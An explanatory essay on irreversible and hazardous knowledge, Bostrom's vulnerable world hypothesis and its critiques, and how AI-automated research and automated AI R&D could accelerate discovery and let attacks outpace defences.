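# Irreversible Discoveries and Hazardous Knowledge in an Age of AI-Driven Research

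## What it means for a discovery to be irreversible

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn with no way to put them back. "We can invent but we cannot un-invent," Bostrom writes. This is a narrower claim than it may seem, because governments and firms give up technologies fairly often. South Africa built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them in the early 1990s, but dismantling them did not erase what its engineers had learned.

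Bostrom claims that once a discovery has spread, no later decision can return the world to how it was before people knew it. Forgetting the discovery would not help for long, because people who took up the same research again would find the same facts. The claim is best read as a strong tendency with exceptions. Practical skill, for example, can die out when nobody practises it. Bostrom also allows that a dangerous period may end if technology regresses or if protection against the danger becomes affordable.

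### Why knowledge resists reversal

Thomas Jefferson gave the basic reason two centuries earlier, in an August 1813 letter that the Monticello archive publishes as *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Isaac McPherson*. He was explaining why ideas make poor private property. An idea belongs to one person only as long as he keeps it to himself. Once he shares it, everybody can have it, and "the reciever [sic] cannot dispossess himself of it." Jefferson added that sharing an idea leaves no one with less of it, just as a man who lights his candle at another's leaves the first one burning.

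Jefferson saw this property of knowledge as a blessing, and for most knowledge it is. When knowledge is dangerous, the same property means that returning what was taken may not undo the harm. A spy who returns a stolen blueprint may still know everything important in it, whereas a thief who returns a stolen machine no longer has it. Copying a file is easy, and anyone can now publish one anonymously to the whole world in a moment.

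No one can verify that the last copy is gone, either. Cryptographers have studied whether someone who holds another person's data can prove that he has deleted it. *Proving Erasure* (2019) explains that he cannot do so with ordinary digital data, because copying classical information (the kind that ordinary computers and books store) leaves no trace, so a server cannot show that it kept no secret backup. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) repeats this point as settled background.

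The one known exception is narrow. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, showed that a sender can encrypt a message into quantum states so that the recipient can later produce ordinary data proving that he has given up any chance of reading it, even if he afterwards gets the key. The method works because nobody can, in general, copy a quantum state. They compare the encrypted message to a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without ever having held it and the key at the same time has lost access to the contents. Quantum deletion therefore works only if the recipient has not yet read the message, so it cannot help with a method that a thousand people have already read. An agreement to destroy dangerous documents would have to rest on trust, or on checks of something other than the documents.

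### Hazards, explicit knowledge and tacit knowledge

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes lies and errors but is otherwise very wide. Bostrom's examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a letter that would tell a dying mother that her son had died in a distant war.

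Hazardous knowledge is a narrower notion, covering only knowledge that makes serious harm easier or more likely once enough people, or the wrong people, have it. The pathogen's sequence and the letter both involve an information hazard, but only the sequence is hazardous knowledge. Calling knowledge hazardous does not mean the world would be better off without it. Bostrom's paper catalogues the ways information can cause harm and deliberately leaves open how those harms compare with the benefits.

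How well this knowledge spreads depends on whether it is explicit or tacit. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) applies this distinction, drawn by the sociologists of science Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, to nuclear weapons. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, so they can store it, copy it and pass it on by impersonal means such as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. People get it by practice or from someone who already has it, usually in person.

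Carrigan illustrates the gap with Iran's centrifuge programme. The engineers had plenty of written information and all the materials they needed, yet a small handling mistake lost them a number of machines and probably weeks of work. They found the cause by trial and error. The episode suggests only that missing skill can slow a programme, since Iran's continued.

### The steps from idea to harm

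A dangerous discovery usually passes through several steps before it hurts anyone. Someone has the idea, someone demonstrates that it works, and someone writes down a method that others can follow. People then acquire the practical skill, obtain the materials and finally use the discovery. The order can vary, but the ways to stop a discovery differ considerably from step to step, as the atomic bomb shows.

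The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, on a walk he took in annoyance after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". An idea is easiest to stop when only one person has it, because that person need only say nothing. Szilard could not count on being the only one to think of it, so he asked fellow physicists not to publish on the subject. Bostrom points out that colleagues have little reason to honor such a request unless they are told why, and telling them why gives them the idea.

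Only secrecy protects a written method, and that protection ends when the first copy gets out. Even while the method stays secret, a successful demonstration can help others repeat the discovery. Bostrom argues that a general idea may be enough guidance for a well-prepared developer, and that knowing something is possible makes others more likely to try and to succeed. After August 1945 every government knew that a fission bomb worked, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. Spies in the American programme had helped, but Bostrom cites an estimate by the historian David Holloway that the Soviet effort would have succeeded within another year or two without them. If that is right, the theft of the written method mattered less than one might expect.

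Practical skill is easier to control because it moves with people. According to Carrigan, states that succeeded in building nuclear weapons almost never recruited foreigners for any significant part of the work. They sent their own scientists abroad to train, often under the heading of civilian energy, and brought them home. A government that wants to slow the spread of skill can therefore watch who comes to its laboratories to learn. Carrigan complains that governments mostly watched for departing experts instead: the United States and Russia worried about weapons scientists leaving Russia, while Russian reactor sites had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers by 2003.

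Control of the bomb has worked best at the stage of obtaining materials. A weapon needs fissile material, which is very hard and expensive to produce. Together with treaties and nonproliferation efforts, this helps explain why only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote, and why nobody believed a terrorist group had ever had one. The last chance to intervene is to prevent a weapon's use, through policing, deterrence or protective technology. No one has used an atomic bomb in war since Nagasaki.

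In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom removes the materials step by imagining that Szilard had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with common household materials. The government might ban nuclear physics, but students shut out of their field would speculate about the reason, employees would let details slip, and scientists abroad would work it out for themselves. Seizing the ingredients would be hopeless because they would be everywhere. The knowledge would be no more permanent than it is in the real world, but it would be far more dangerous, because almost nothing beyond the idea would be left to control. How much a discovery's permanence matters therefore depends on how hard nature and technology make the later steps, which nobody knows for certain in advance.

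### What a discovery can fix for good

Besides changing what people can do, a discovery can change what rivals believe about one another, or what people think and value. The last two can happen without anyone building anything.

The launch of Sputnik 1 undid the American claim to technological superiority without taking any ability away from the United States. Bostrom describes the Apollo programme as a direct response to the embarrassment. The repeated prisoner's dilemma, from game theory, is a cleaner example. Two players meet again and again, and in each round either can gain by cheating the other. They may still cooperate to keep each other's goodwill for later rounds, as long as neither knows when the game will end. If both learn the number of rounds, both cheat in the last one because there is no goodwill left to protect. Both can foresee this, so they have nothing to protect in the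 second-to-last round either. The same reasoning applies back to the first round, so learning a true and seemingly harmless fact ends cooperation that benefited them both.

Bostrom suggests that similar considerations may have led the Cold War superpowers to keep their strategic postures somewhat ambiguous, since a threat to run a risk of war works only while the outcome is uncertain. Such beliefs are not quite as permanent as knowledge of a method, because a government that fears a rival's secret programme can learn that the programme does not exist. But it cannot undo having suspected one, and by then it may have started a programme of its own.

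Information can also change people's outlook. Bostrom lists the risks that an idea may combine badly with its audience's other beliefs and that some kinds of knowledge may alter a person's basic attitude to life, as Nietzsche feared too much history would. He adds that, on some accounts of well-being, simply knowing something may make a person worse off, for instance if innocence is valuable in itself. His later paper includes ideologies and memes among the inventions that might be ruinous.

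The case for irreversibility is weaker here, because people do abandon creeds. But someone whose values have changed will judge the change by the new values and may see no reason to go back. That may be no loss. Bostrom notes, for example, that the complete abolition of slavery is a radical idea where slavery is the established order.

These differences matter to anyone who hopes to postpone a hard question, such as whether to develop some technology at all, until there is time to think. Postponement helps only while the choice stays open. Bostrom gives an example from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. Suppose the calculations had instead left a 1 per cent chance, and settling the matter would have taken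 ten more years of study. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they would also have feared that Germany would not, and might have decided that testing the bomb was the smaller risk. Everyone involved could have preferred to wait and still gone ahead, because people in more than one country already had the idea of the bomb.

### Automated research systems

An automated research system is an AI system that carries out research steps, such as proposing hypotheses, running experiments or writing proofs, with limited human direction. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the term "AI scientist" for much the same thing, and requires that the system can take a research project from hypothesis to result in a closed loop. The amount of human direction varies widely. In *Quo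 Vadis?*, a survey of AI in science, Jedlička (2026) describes a continuum from AI assistants, which respond to a researcher's requests, to agents, which break a goal into parts and pursue it through many stages. Some systems also direct laboratory robots. Jedlička finds that current agents still work under human supervision.

A chemistry project from autumn 2026 illustrates the present state of AI-driven research. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, describes how Google and Molecule.one connected Google's model Gemini 4 Argon to Maria, the system behind Molecule.one's robotic laboratory, and asked the two systems to propose a new research direction with light guidance. Within three days they had proposed a way to remove a single nitrogen atom from a molecule and produced a detailed plan. In half an hour, Maria then laid out 384 experiments, which chemists adjusted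 and the robots ran.

Nearly all of the experiments failed. Human chemists traced the failures to two starting materials, used in almost every experiment, that reacted badly with each other. Neither the people nor the machines had predicted this. One experiment that used neither material had worked. The system planned a new round without either one, and 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. A month after the start, the team had a reaction that worked on many different starting compounds.

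In that month the machines carried out several of the steps between an idea and a working result, and people diagnosed the problem when something went wrong. Tomašev and colleagues worry about the step that requires practical skill. They call specialised expertise and tacit knowledge one of the main historical safeguards against catastrophic misuse, and warn that AI scientists connected to automated laboratories may let untrusted people get around it. For biology, they also cite evaluations in which general language models added only marginally to what an internet search provides. Those evaluations date from 2023 and 2024 and tested language models without a robotic laboratory, so they provide little evidence about the two combined.

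The chemistry project suggests that automation shifts the barrier more than it removes it. According to Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, ordinary laboratories are so closely designed around human workers that automating one part only exposes a bottleneck in the next, so the company built its hardware and AI models together. Much of the skill that trained workers once supplied is now built into equipment that few organisations have, and the owners of such a laboratory can still decide which experiments it runs.

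## The argument that some discovery will be ruinous by default

It was luck that the materials for an atomic bomb turned out to be hard to make. Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" considers what would happen if some later discovery made a destructive weapon easier to build.

In Bostrom's urn, white balls are beneficial discoveries, and grey balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings. He thinks the balls humanity has drawn so far have done far more good than harm. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it." Nobody seems to have drawn one. Inventions have ruined peoples who did not make them, as European ships and weapons did in the Americas and Australia, but the inventors survived. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball because it has "just been lucky," not because anyone was cautious.

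Bad luck might look like "easy nukes", his thought experiment about a nuclear bomb that people could make at home. He imagines that bans on research and ingredients fail, leading to one of two outcomes. In the better one, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, while governments watch everyone and execute people for possessing the wrong materials. In the worse one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has collapsed so far that nobody can build a bomb from what remains. Survivors would still pass down the knowledge of how to make one, so the danger would return as soon as their descendants relearned how to generate electricity.

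No general physical principle prevents this. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. Real weapons are expensive for other reasons, and a different way of producing the same energy might have avoided that expense.

### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

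Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and defines it by three features. First, states cannot monitor and stop people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Every government forbids murder, for example, but none has eliminated it. Second, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital security interests are involved. Third, people and governments have a wide range of motives. Many pursue money, power or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. The word "anarchic" therefore applies to individuals as well as to states.

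Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that many deaths would be more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. The Great Depression probably cut world GDP by no more than 15 per cent, and the world economy soon made up most of the loss.

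He deliberately sets the bar below extinction. He wants to know whether continuing as we are could be bad enough to justify drastic political change, and he thinks the occasional destruction of whole regions would be bad enough. The lower bar also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, so someone can accept it and still expect humanity to survive.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but adds that it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen calls the rival view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". Roughly, it holds that we are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. The two hypotheses are not exact opposites, and Nielsen treats them as positions with a continuum between them. For example, a world in which some invention kills a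 fifth of humanity and the rest recover would fit Bostrom's hypothesis without refuting the Friendly World Hypothesis.

### Four types of vulnerability

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilization with it. Bostrom's example is "easy nukes", but a more destructive weapon could be harder to make and still qualify. He imagines that a single crude nuclear device takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same effort instead produced a biological agent that could kill billions after one release, one successful group would be enough, and he expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years.

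In most versions of "easy nukes," hundreds of people acting separately would each destroy a city, so no one would need to be able to destroy civilization alone. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people.

Bostrom suggests that halving the number of willing attackers would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be. If a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks it may be about equally likely that the person could kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Devastation today means about 1.2 billion deaths, so the number of attackers needed would be 1,200, 120, 12, two or one respectively. All five versions end in devastation whether 8,000 people are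 willing or 4,000.

Bostrom's figure can be reconstructed with a little algebra. Let R be the number of people willing to use the technology and T the number needed to cause devastation. Devastation follows if T is no larger than R. Suppose T is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale starting at one, so that a value between 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 10 and 100. The chance of devastation is then proportional to log R, and halving R lowers it by the fraction log 2 / log R. This relative reduction is 10 per cent if R is 1,000, about 8 per cent if R is 8,000 and 5 per cent if R is a million.

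The result depends heavily on where the scale starts. If devastation always took at least 1,000 people, halving a residual of 8,000 would cut the risk by a third. Bostrom also acknowledges that screening people can help during the first few years of a technology, when perhaps only the staff of certain laboratories can use it.

The other types of vulnerability do not require anyone to want a catastrophe. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have ordinary incentives to do so. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s each superpower had a reasonably secure ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because its enemy could not expect to find all its missile submarines. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were very hard to detect. The side that struck first would have escaped fairly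 lightly, or believed that it would, and each side's fear that the other would strike first could have been enough to start a war.

A Type-2b vulnerability arises when many people each have a reason to do a little damage, and the combined damage is ruinous. In "worse global warming", Bostrom imagines that the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that we were heading for 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about 3. Each driver or factory would contribute very little to this warming, but their combined emissions would ruin everyone.

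He doubts that goodwill would solve such a problem. He considers an action that saves each person who takes it a share of their annual income but destroys civilization if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, that would avert disaster only if the saving were between 1 and 2 per cent.

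A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden risk that causes devastation by accident. In Bostrom's example, "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment sets off a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this risk and found it negligible. Bostrom worries less about extreme bad luck than about an error in the analysis. Before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons (range 4 to 8). The bomb yielded 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would contribute nothing.

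Bostrom reserves Type 0 for cases in which people would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated well. If the Manhattan Project's leaders had accepted a 1 per cent risk of igniting the atmosphere because they feared a German bomb, he would treat the case as closer to Type 2a, since rivalry would have driven the decision. The distinction matters because better calculations do little to help people who already know the risk and feel unable to stop. It is also part of why he concludes that only far stronger preventive policing and global governance would protect against most vulnerabilities.

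### The urn with numbers

Suppose each discovery has the same chance p of being a black ball, whatever came before it. The chance of having drawn at least one black ball after n discoveries is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 1,000, this is about 9.5 per cent after 100 discoveries, 63 per cent after 1,000 and more than 99 per cent after 5,000. Bostrom gives no value for p, and 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, but for any p above zero the chance approaches certainty if research goes on long enough.

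This calculation assumes that draws are independent, so that no discovery makes another safer or more dangerous, that the chance of drawing a black ball stays constant, and that nobody can tell a ball's colour before drawing it. The assumption of a constant chance alone makes a great difference. If the chance started at 1 in 1,000 and fell by 1 per cent with each discovery, the chance of ever drawing a black ball would never exceed about 9.5 per cent, however long research continued. The case for eventual ruin therefore requires both that every discovery carries some risk and that the risk does not shrink too fast. Better foresight or protection might shrink it, while new tools that make destruction easier could make it grow.

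*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to use history to bound p. It counts about 100 million patents and 120 million scientific papers, and allows for up to a billion discoveries in all. If the risk had been constant, humanity's survival would be more likely than not only if p were below about 1 in 300 million, or 1 in 1.4 billion on the higher count. A p of 1 in 1,000 therefore makes sense only for rare and major discoveries.

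The essay projects that people might make 3 billion inventions a year two centuries from now. If p were then at the lower of those bounds, humanity would have only a 12 per cent chance of getting through a typical year. The true risk could be much smaller than the bound, or zero, but the record does not rule out a risk this high.

Nielsen gives a further reason to distrust the record. He argues that dangerous weapons usually come from understanding that directs a search, so a long run of safe discoveries made with less understanding is weak evidence about discoveries made with more. His example is Ice-9, a fictional form of water that would make all other water freeze. He does not think Ice-9 is likely, but he rejects the argument that it cannot exist because chance would have produced it by now. Water molecules can arrange themselves in so many ways that billions of years of chance would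 try only a minute fraction of them, whereas someone who understood water deeply could go straight to any dangerous arrangements.

### Whether foresight and protection defeat the argument

Understanding can also help people avoid a danger. In his comment *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom's urn treats invention as essentially random. He notes that all three features of the semi-anarchic condition matter only after a dangerous technology exists. He would rather make invention itself less random.

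Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games that show which inventions lead to which. Researchers could then locate the black balls and leave them in the urn. Bostrom calls giving up technology in general "exceedingly unpromising". Ćirković answers that repairing a car looks just as unpromising to someone who knows nothing about its thousands of parts, but a good mechanic has a rough mental map and finds the fault. He responds to the objection that the space of technologies is too complex to map by pointing out that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible, as Auguste Comte was when he argued that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of distant stars.

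This is a fair objection to the simplest version of the urn, and Bostrom partly anticipates it by suggesting that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour. Some dangers are visible early. People can recognize a bioweapon, for example, before they finish developing it. But a mechanic's map comes from long experience of cars that broke down, and we have no comparable experience of civilizations destroyed by their own inventions. Experts also err in both directions. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

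Nielsen also describes an imaginary planet where a map would fail. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and magnesium dust covers the ground. Fire is practically unknown because carbon dioxide smothers most fires. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so one intense spark with a little oxygen could set the whole surface alight. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and by then starting the fire would be trivial.

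On that planet, finding the black ball would be nearly the same as drawing it. A detailed map of dangerous technologies might itself be hazardous knowledge, for the same reason that Szilard found it hard to explain his worries to colleagues. Ćirković's map would help most where people can recognize a danger well before they know how to bring it about. Even then, it would not stop rival states from pursuing a tempting weapon.

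The assumption that discoveries are independent is easier to attack. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that one discovery can change the colour of another, as when a cheap and effective vaccine makes a pathogen less dangerous. If every black ball has at least one antidote among the white ones, the essay argues, humanity is safest when many people draw many balls at once, because an antidote is then more likely to arrive no later than the danger. In the simplest case, with one black ball and one antidote, drawing both together removes the risk entirely.

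A commenter on the essay replied that an antidote must be deployed as well as discovered. Someone may need to use a destructive technology only once, whereas protection may have to work everywhere and all the time. The commenter granted that far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, which helps the defenders.

The claim that every black ball has an antidote is the weaker part of the argument. The essay supports it by pointing out that white balls greatly outnumber black ones, but having many useful inventions does not mean that any of them counters a particular weapon. Bostrom, for instance, doubts that protection against nuclear weapons is possible at all. The objection does show that the 63 per cent in the simple model cannot serve as a forecast, because earlier discoveries affect the danger of later ones.

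### Whether enough people want catastrophe

*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a tentative essay, questions how much danger the apocalyptic residual poses. Terrorists who cause destruction for a political goal might accept a compromise. Groups that want destruction for its own sake are fewer and, in the essay's view, probably less capable. They would also need the knowledge and the means. Terrible acts already seem fairly easy to commit, yet catastrophes keep not happening. Perhaps catastrophes are harder to cause than they look, the people who want them are less competent than we imagine, or existing defences work better than we think.

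This is reasonable evidence about the present, when the means are still scarce. But in a Type-1 vulnerability the means have, by definition, become easy to get and use, so competence matters much less. Some groups have had the motive. Bostrom notes that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. The disagreement is therefore about whether any technology will ever make mass destruction that easy, and the rarity of past catastrophes does little to settle it. A shortage of malicious people also does not protect against a safe first strike, runaway warming or an accident.

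The same essay notes that Bostrom's hypothesis is conditional on continued technological development, so a world that stopped inventing would not refute it. He thinks a complete halt is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but he supports giving up particularly dangerous lines of work.

### Stronger states as a danger

Much of the criticism concerns Bostrom's remedy. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that states have come closest to causing devastation on the scale he describes. By its figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of their own population. A world state strong enough to stop every dangerous act would need to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, block harmless inventions that might shift the balance of power, and seek ever more destructive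 weapons. The essay concludes that such a state would search the urn specifically for black balls. If a narrow group captured the state, no rival government would be left to resist.

Bostrom raises several of these worries in his paper. He writes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might permanently end political progress. He also describes a variant of Type 2a in which regimes kill much of their own populations, for example once a centralized AI police force could suppress any revolt. He does not judge whether stronger policing and global governance would be good on balance.

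A commenter on the essay complained that it attacks Bostrom for recommending what he only analyses. The complaint is mostly right, but Bostrom's list of policy implications states that a general capacity to deal with some black balls would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", so readers understandably took it as advice. The critics could be correct about the remedy and the hypothesis could also be true, in which case humanity would have no safe general protection.

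Ćirković also objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group, and proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of it. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity, and later invites an alien civilization to invade the Earth. Surveillance meant to contain would-be destroyers could drift towards totalitarianism, create more of them, and so seem to justify more surveillance. A novel is not evidence that this happens often, and Ćirković calls for research. He does not accuse Bostrom of promoting tyranny, and he accepts that extreme surveillance might prove necessary in an unlucky world.

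How much the effect matters depends on how many people it takes to cause devastation. On the assumptions behind Bostrom's estimate, Type-1 risk changes slowly as the residual grows or shrinks. If repression increased the number of would-be destroyers tenfold, from 8,000 to 80,000, the risk would rise by only about a quarter. Ćirković, however, thinks that even Type-1 attacks probably require some minimum number of people working together. If he is right, the size of the residual matters more, and so does any government action that enlarges it.

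## What changes when research speeds up

In the urn model, the chance of having drawn a black ball depends on how many discoveries people have made, not on how quickly they made them. Speed still matters because people need time to notice a danger, agree on a response and build protection, and research can speed up even if those steps don't.

### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, makes the case for a large acceleration in research. It measures AI research effort by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because AI companies expand the computing power available for running their models about 2.5-fold and the cost of running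 a model of a given ability falls about tenfold.

Growth in AI research effort hardly affects the total while AI does little of the research, but that would change quickly. If AI's contribution grew 25-fold a year, it would go from 1 per cent of the human contribution to matching it in under a year and a half. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human research effort within two decades, and could come close in well under one.

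Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones and because people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard economic model and find that a century of progress in ten years would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, AI companies can no longer scale up training runs and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which in the model is enough for more than 300 years' worth of progress at the current rate.

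Research also takes physical work, such as building equipment and running experiments, and a drug trial in people takes time however many analysts study the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on designing the rest. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could add up to a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. To be safe, they raise the required growth in effort to 10,000-fold, and their conservative scenario still exceeds that by a factor of a thousand.

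That safety margin is an assumption. Nobody has measured how far thinking can replace experiments in general, and if a field needs four years of trials, extra thinking won't shorten them. The point about averages is sounder, but it offers little reassurance about protection. If computer science raced ahead while medicine stood still, the world could have its century of progress and be much more dangerous.

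MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that uneven acceleration is the problem. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. If people also thought and talked ten times faster, history would take the same course, only sooner. But people would not speed up, so it would be like living through the century at its normal pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

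Institutions have fixed schedules too. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine. American regulators held a key advisory meeting almost a month after the companies announced the trial results, possibly because the regulators' rules require at least 15 days' public notice.

### The feedback loop in AI research

Progress could be faster still if AI systems did most of the work of improving AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask whether this could lead to an intelligence explosion, by which they mean years of AI progress compressed into months or less. The paper has more than 20 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

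AI research speeds up in a loop, as better AI systems do more of the research and that research produces better systems. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can put an improved system to work almost at once, whereas new chips and factories take years. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model produces) a day, and models use about 500,000 on a research task that would take a person up to a working day. At that rate, the models could do the work of 20 million researchers, assuming that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. The paper allows for a tenfold error in either direction.

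Whether the loop accelerates depends on a quantity called the returns to research effort, or r. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort that goes into improving it. Chan and colleagues assume that

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ reflects how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β reflects how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Once AI systems do all the research, E is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If r is 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls.

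Chan and colleagues take their values from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

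The uncertainty is large. The 90 per cent intervals for two of the three areas extend below 1, one of them as far as 0.38. With λ at 0.8 and β at 1, for example, each doubling would take about 15 per cent longer than the one before, and automation would produce a burst of progress that died away. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds of an accelerating software loop at roughly even, which seems a fairer reading of the evidence than any single value of r.

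Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions. The first is diminishing returns, which r already accounts for. The second is a shortage of computing power and data. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on computers, and the limited evidence suggests that the loop cannot take off if those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. The third is that some tasks may resist automation and hold up everything else, and there is hardly any data on which tasks those would be. The fourth is that some processes are slow. A large training run can take three months or more, although a company can avoid part of the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

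### How speed can reverse the order of attack and defence

Faster research would affect attackers and defenders differently. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, whereas people must manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one recipient at a time. Attack and defence are more balanced in computer security, since both consist largely of software, though organisations may still be slow to install fixes.

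AI can put an attack ahead of its defence by speeding up design but not testing. Suppose that an attack technology takes ten years to design and needs no trials, while the defence against it takes four years to design and four more to test. If both projects start together, the defence is ready after eight years, two years before the attack. Now suppose that AI makes design ten times faster but cannot shorten the trials. The attack is ready after one year and the defence after 0.4 + 4 = 4.4 years. Although the defence is ready 3.6 years sooner than before, it is now 3.4 years behind the attack.

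| Design speed-up | Attack arrives after | Defence arrives after | Position of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 8 years | 2 years early |
| 1.5 times | 6.7 years | 6.7 years | Level |
| 3 times | 3.3 years | 5.3 years | 2 years late |
| 10 times | 1 year | 4.4 years | 3.4 years late |
| 100 times | 0.1 years | 4.0 years | 3.9 years late |

A modest speed-up is enough to put the attack first. If the attack takes D years to design, the defence takes d years to design and T years to test, and design speeds up by a factor s, the defence comes first only while s is less than (D − d)/T. Here that is 6/4, so a 50 per cent speed-up eliminates the defence's lead. Beyond that, the delay between attack and defence grows towards a limit of four years, the length of the trials. To stay ahead at a tenfold speed-up, the defenders would have to finish their trials in about seven months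 or start well before the attackers.

This result assumes that the attack has no slow steps of its own. Many weapons do have them, such as producing the fissile material for an atomic bomb. If the imaginary attack also needed four years of construction that AI could not speed up, the defence would stay ahead however fast research became. At tenfold speed, the attack would arrive after five years and the defence after 4.4. In the long run, the outcome depends on which side has more work that AI cannot speed up. The danger is therefore greatest where the attack mostly requires knowledge and the defence mostly requires testing, manufacturing and delivery.

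The example also assumes that both sides start together, but defenders often cannot begin until they know what they are defending against. In that case acceleration helps them, because a tenfold speed-up would cut the wait for protection after an attack appeared from eight years to 4.4. But attacks would also come more often. If a new attack technology appeared every year instead of every ten years, the world would lack protection against four or five at any time, rather than one at most.

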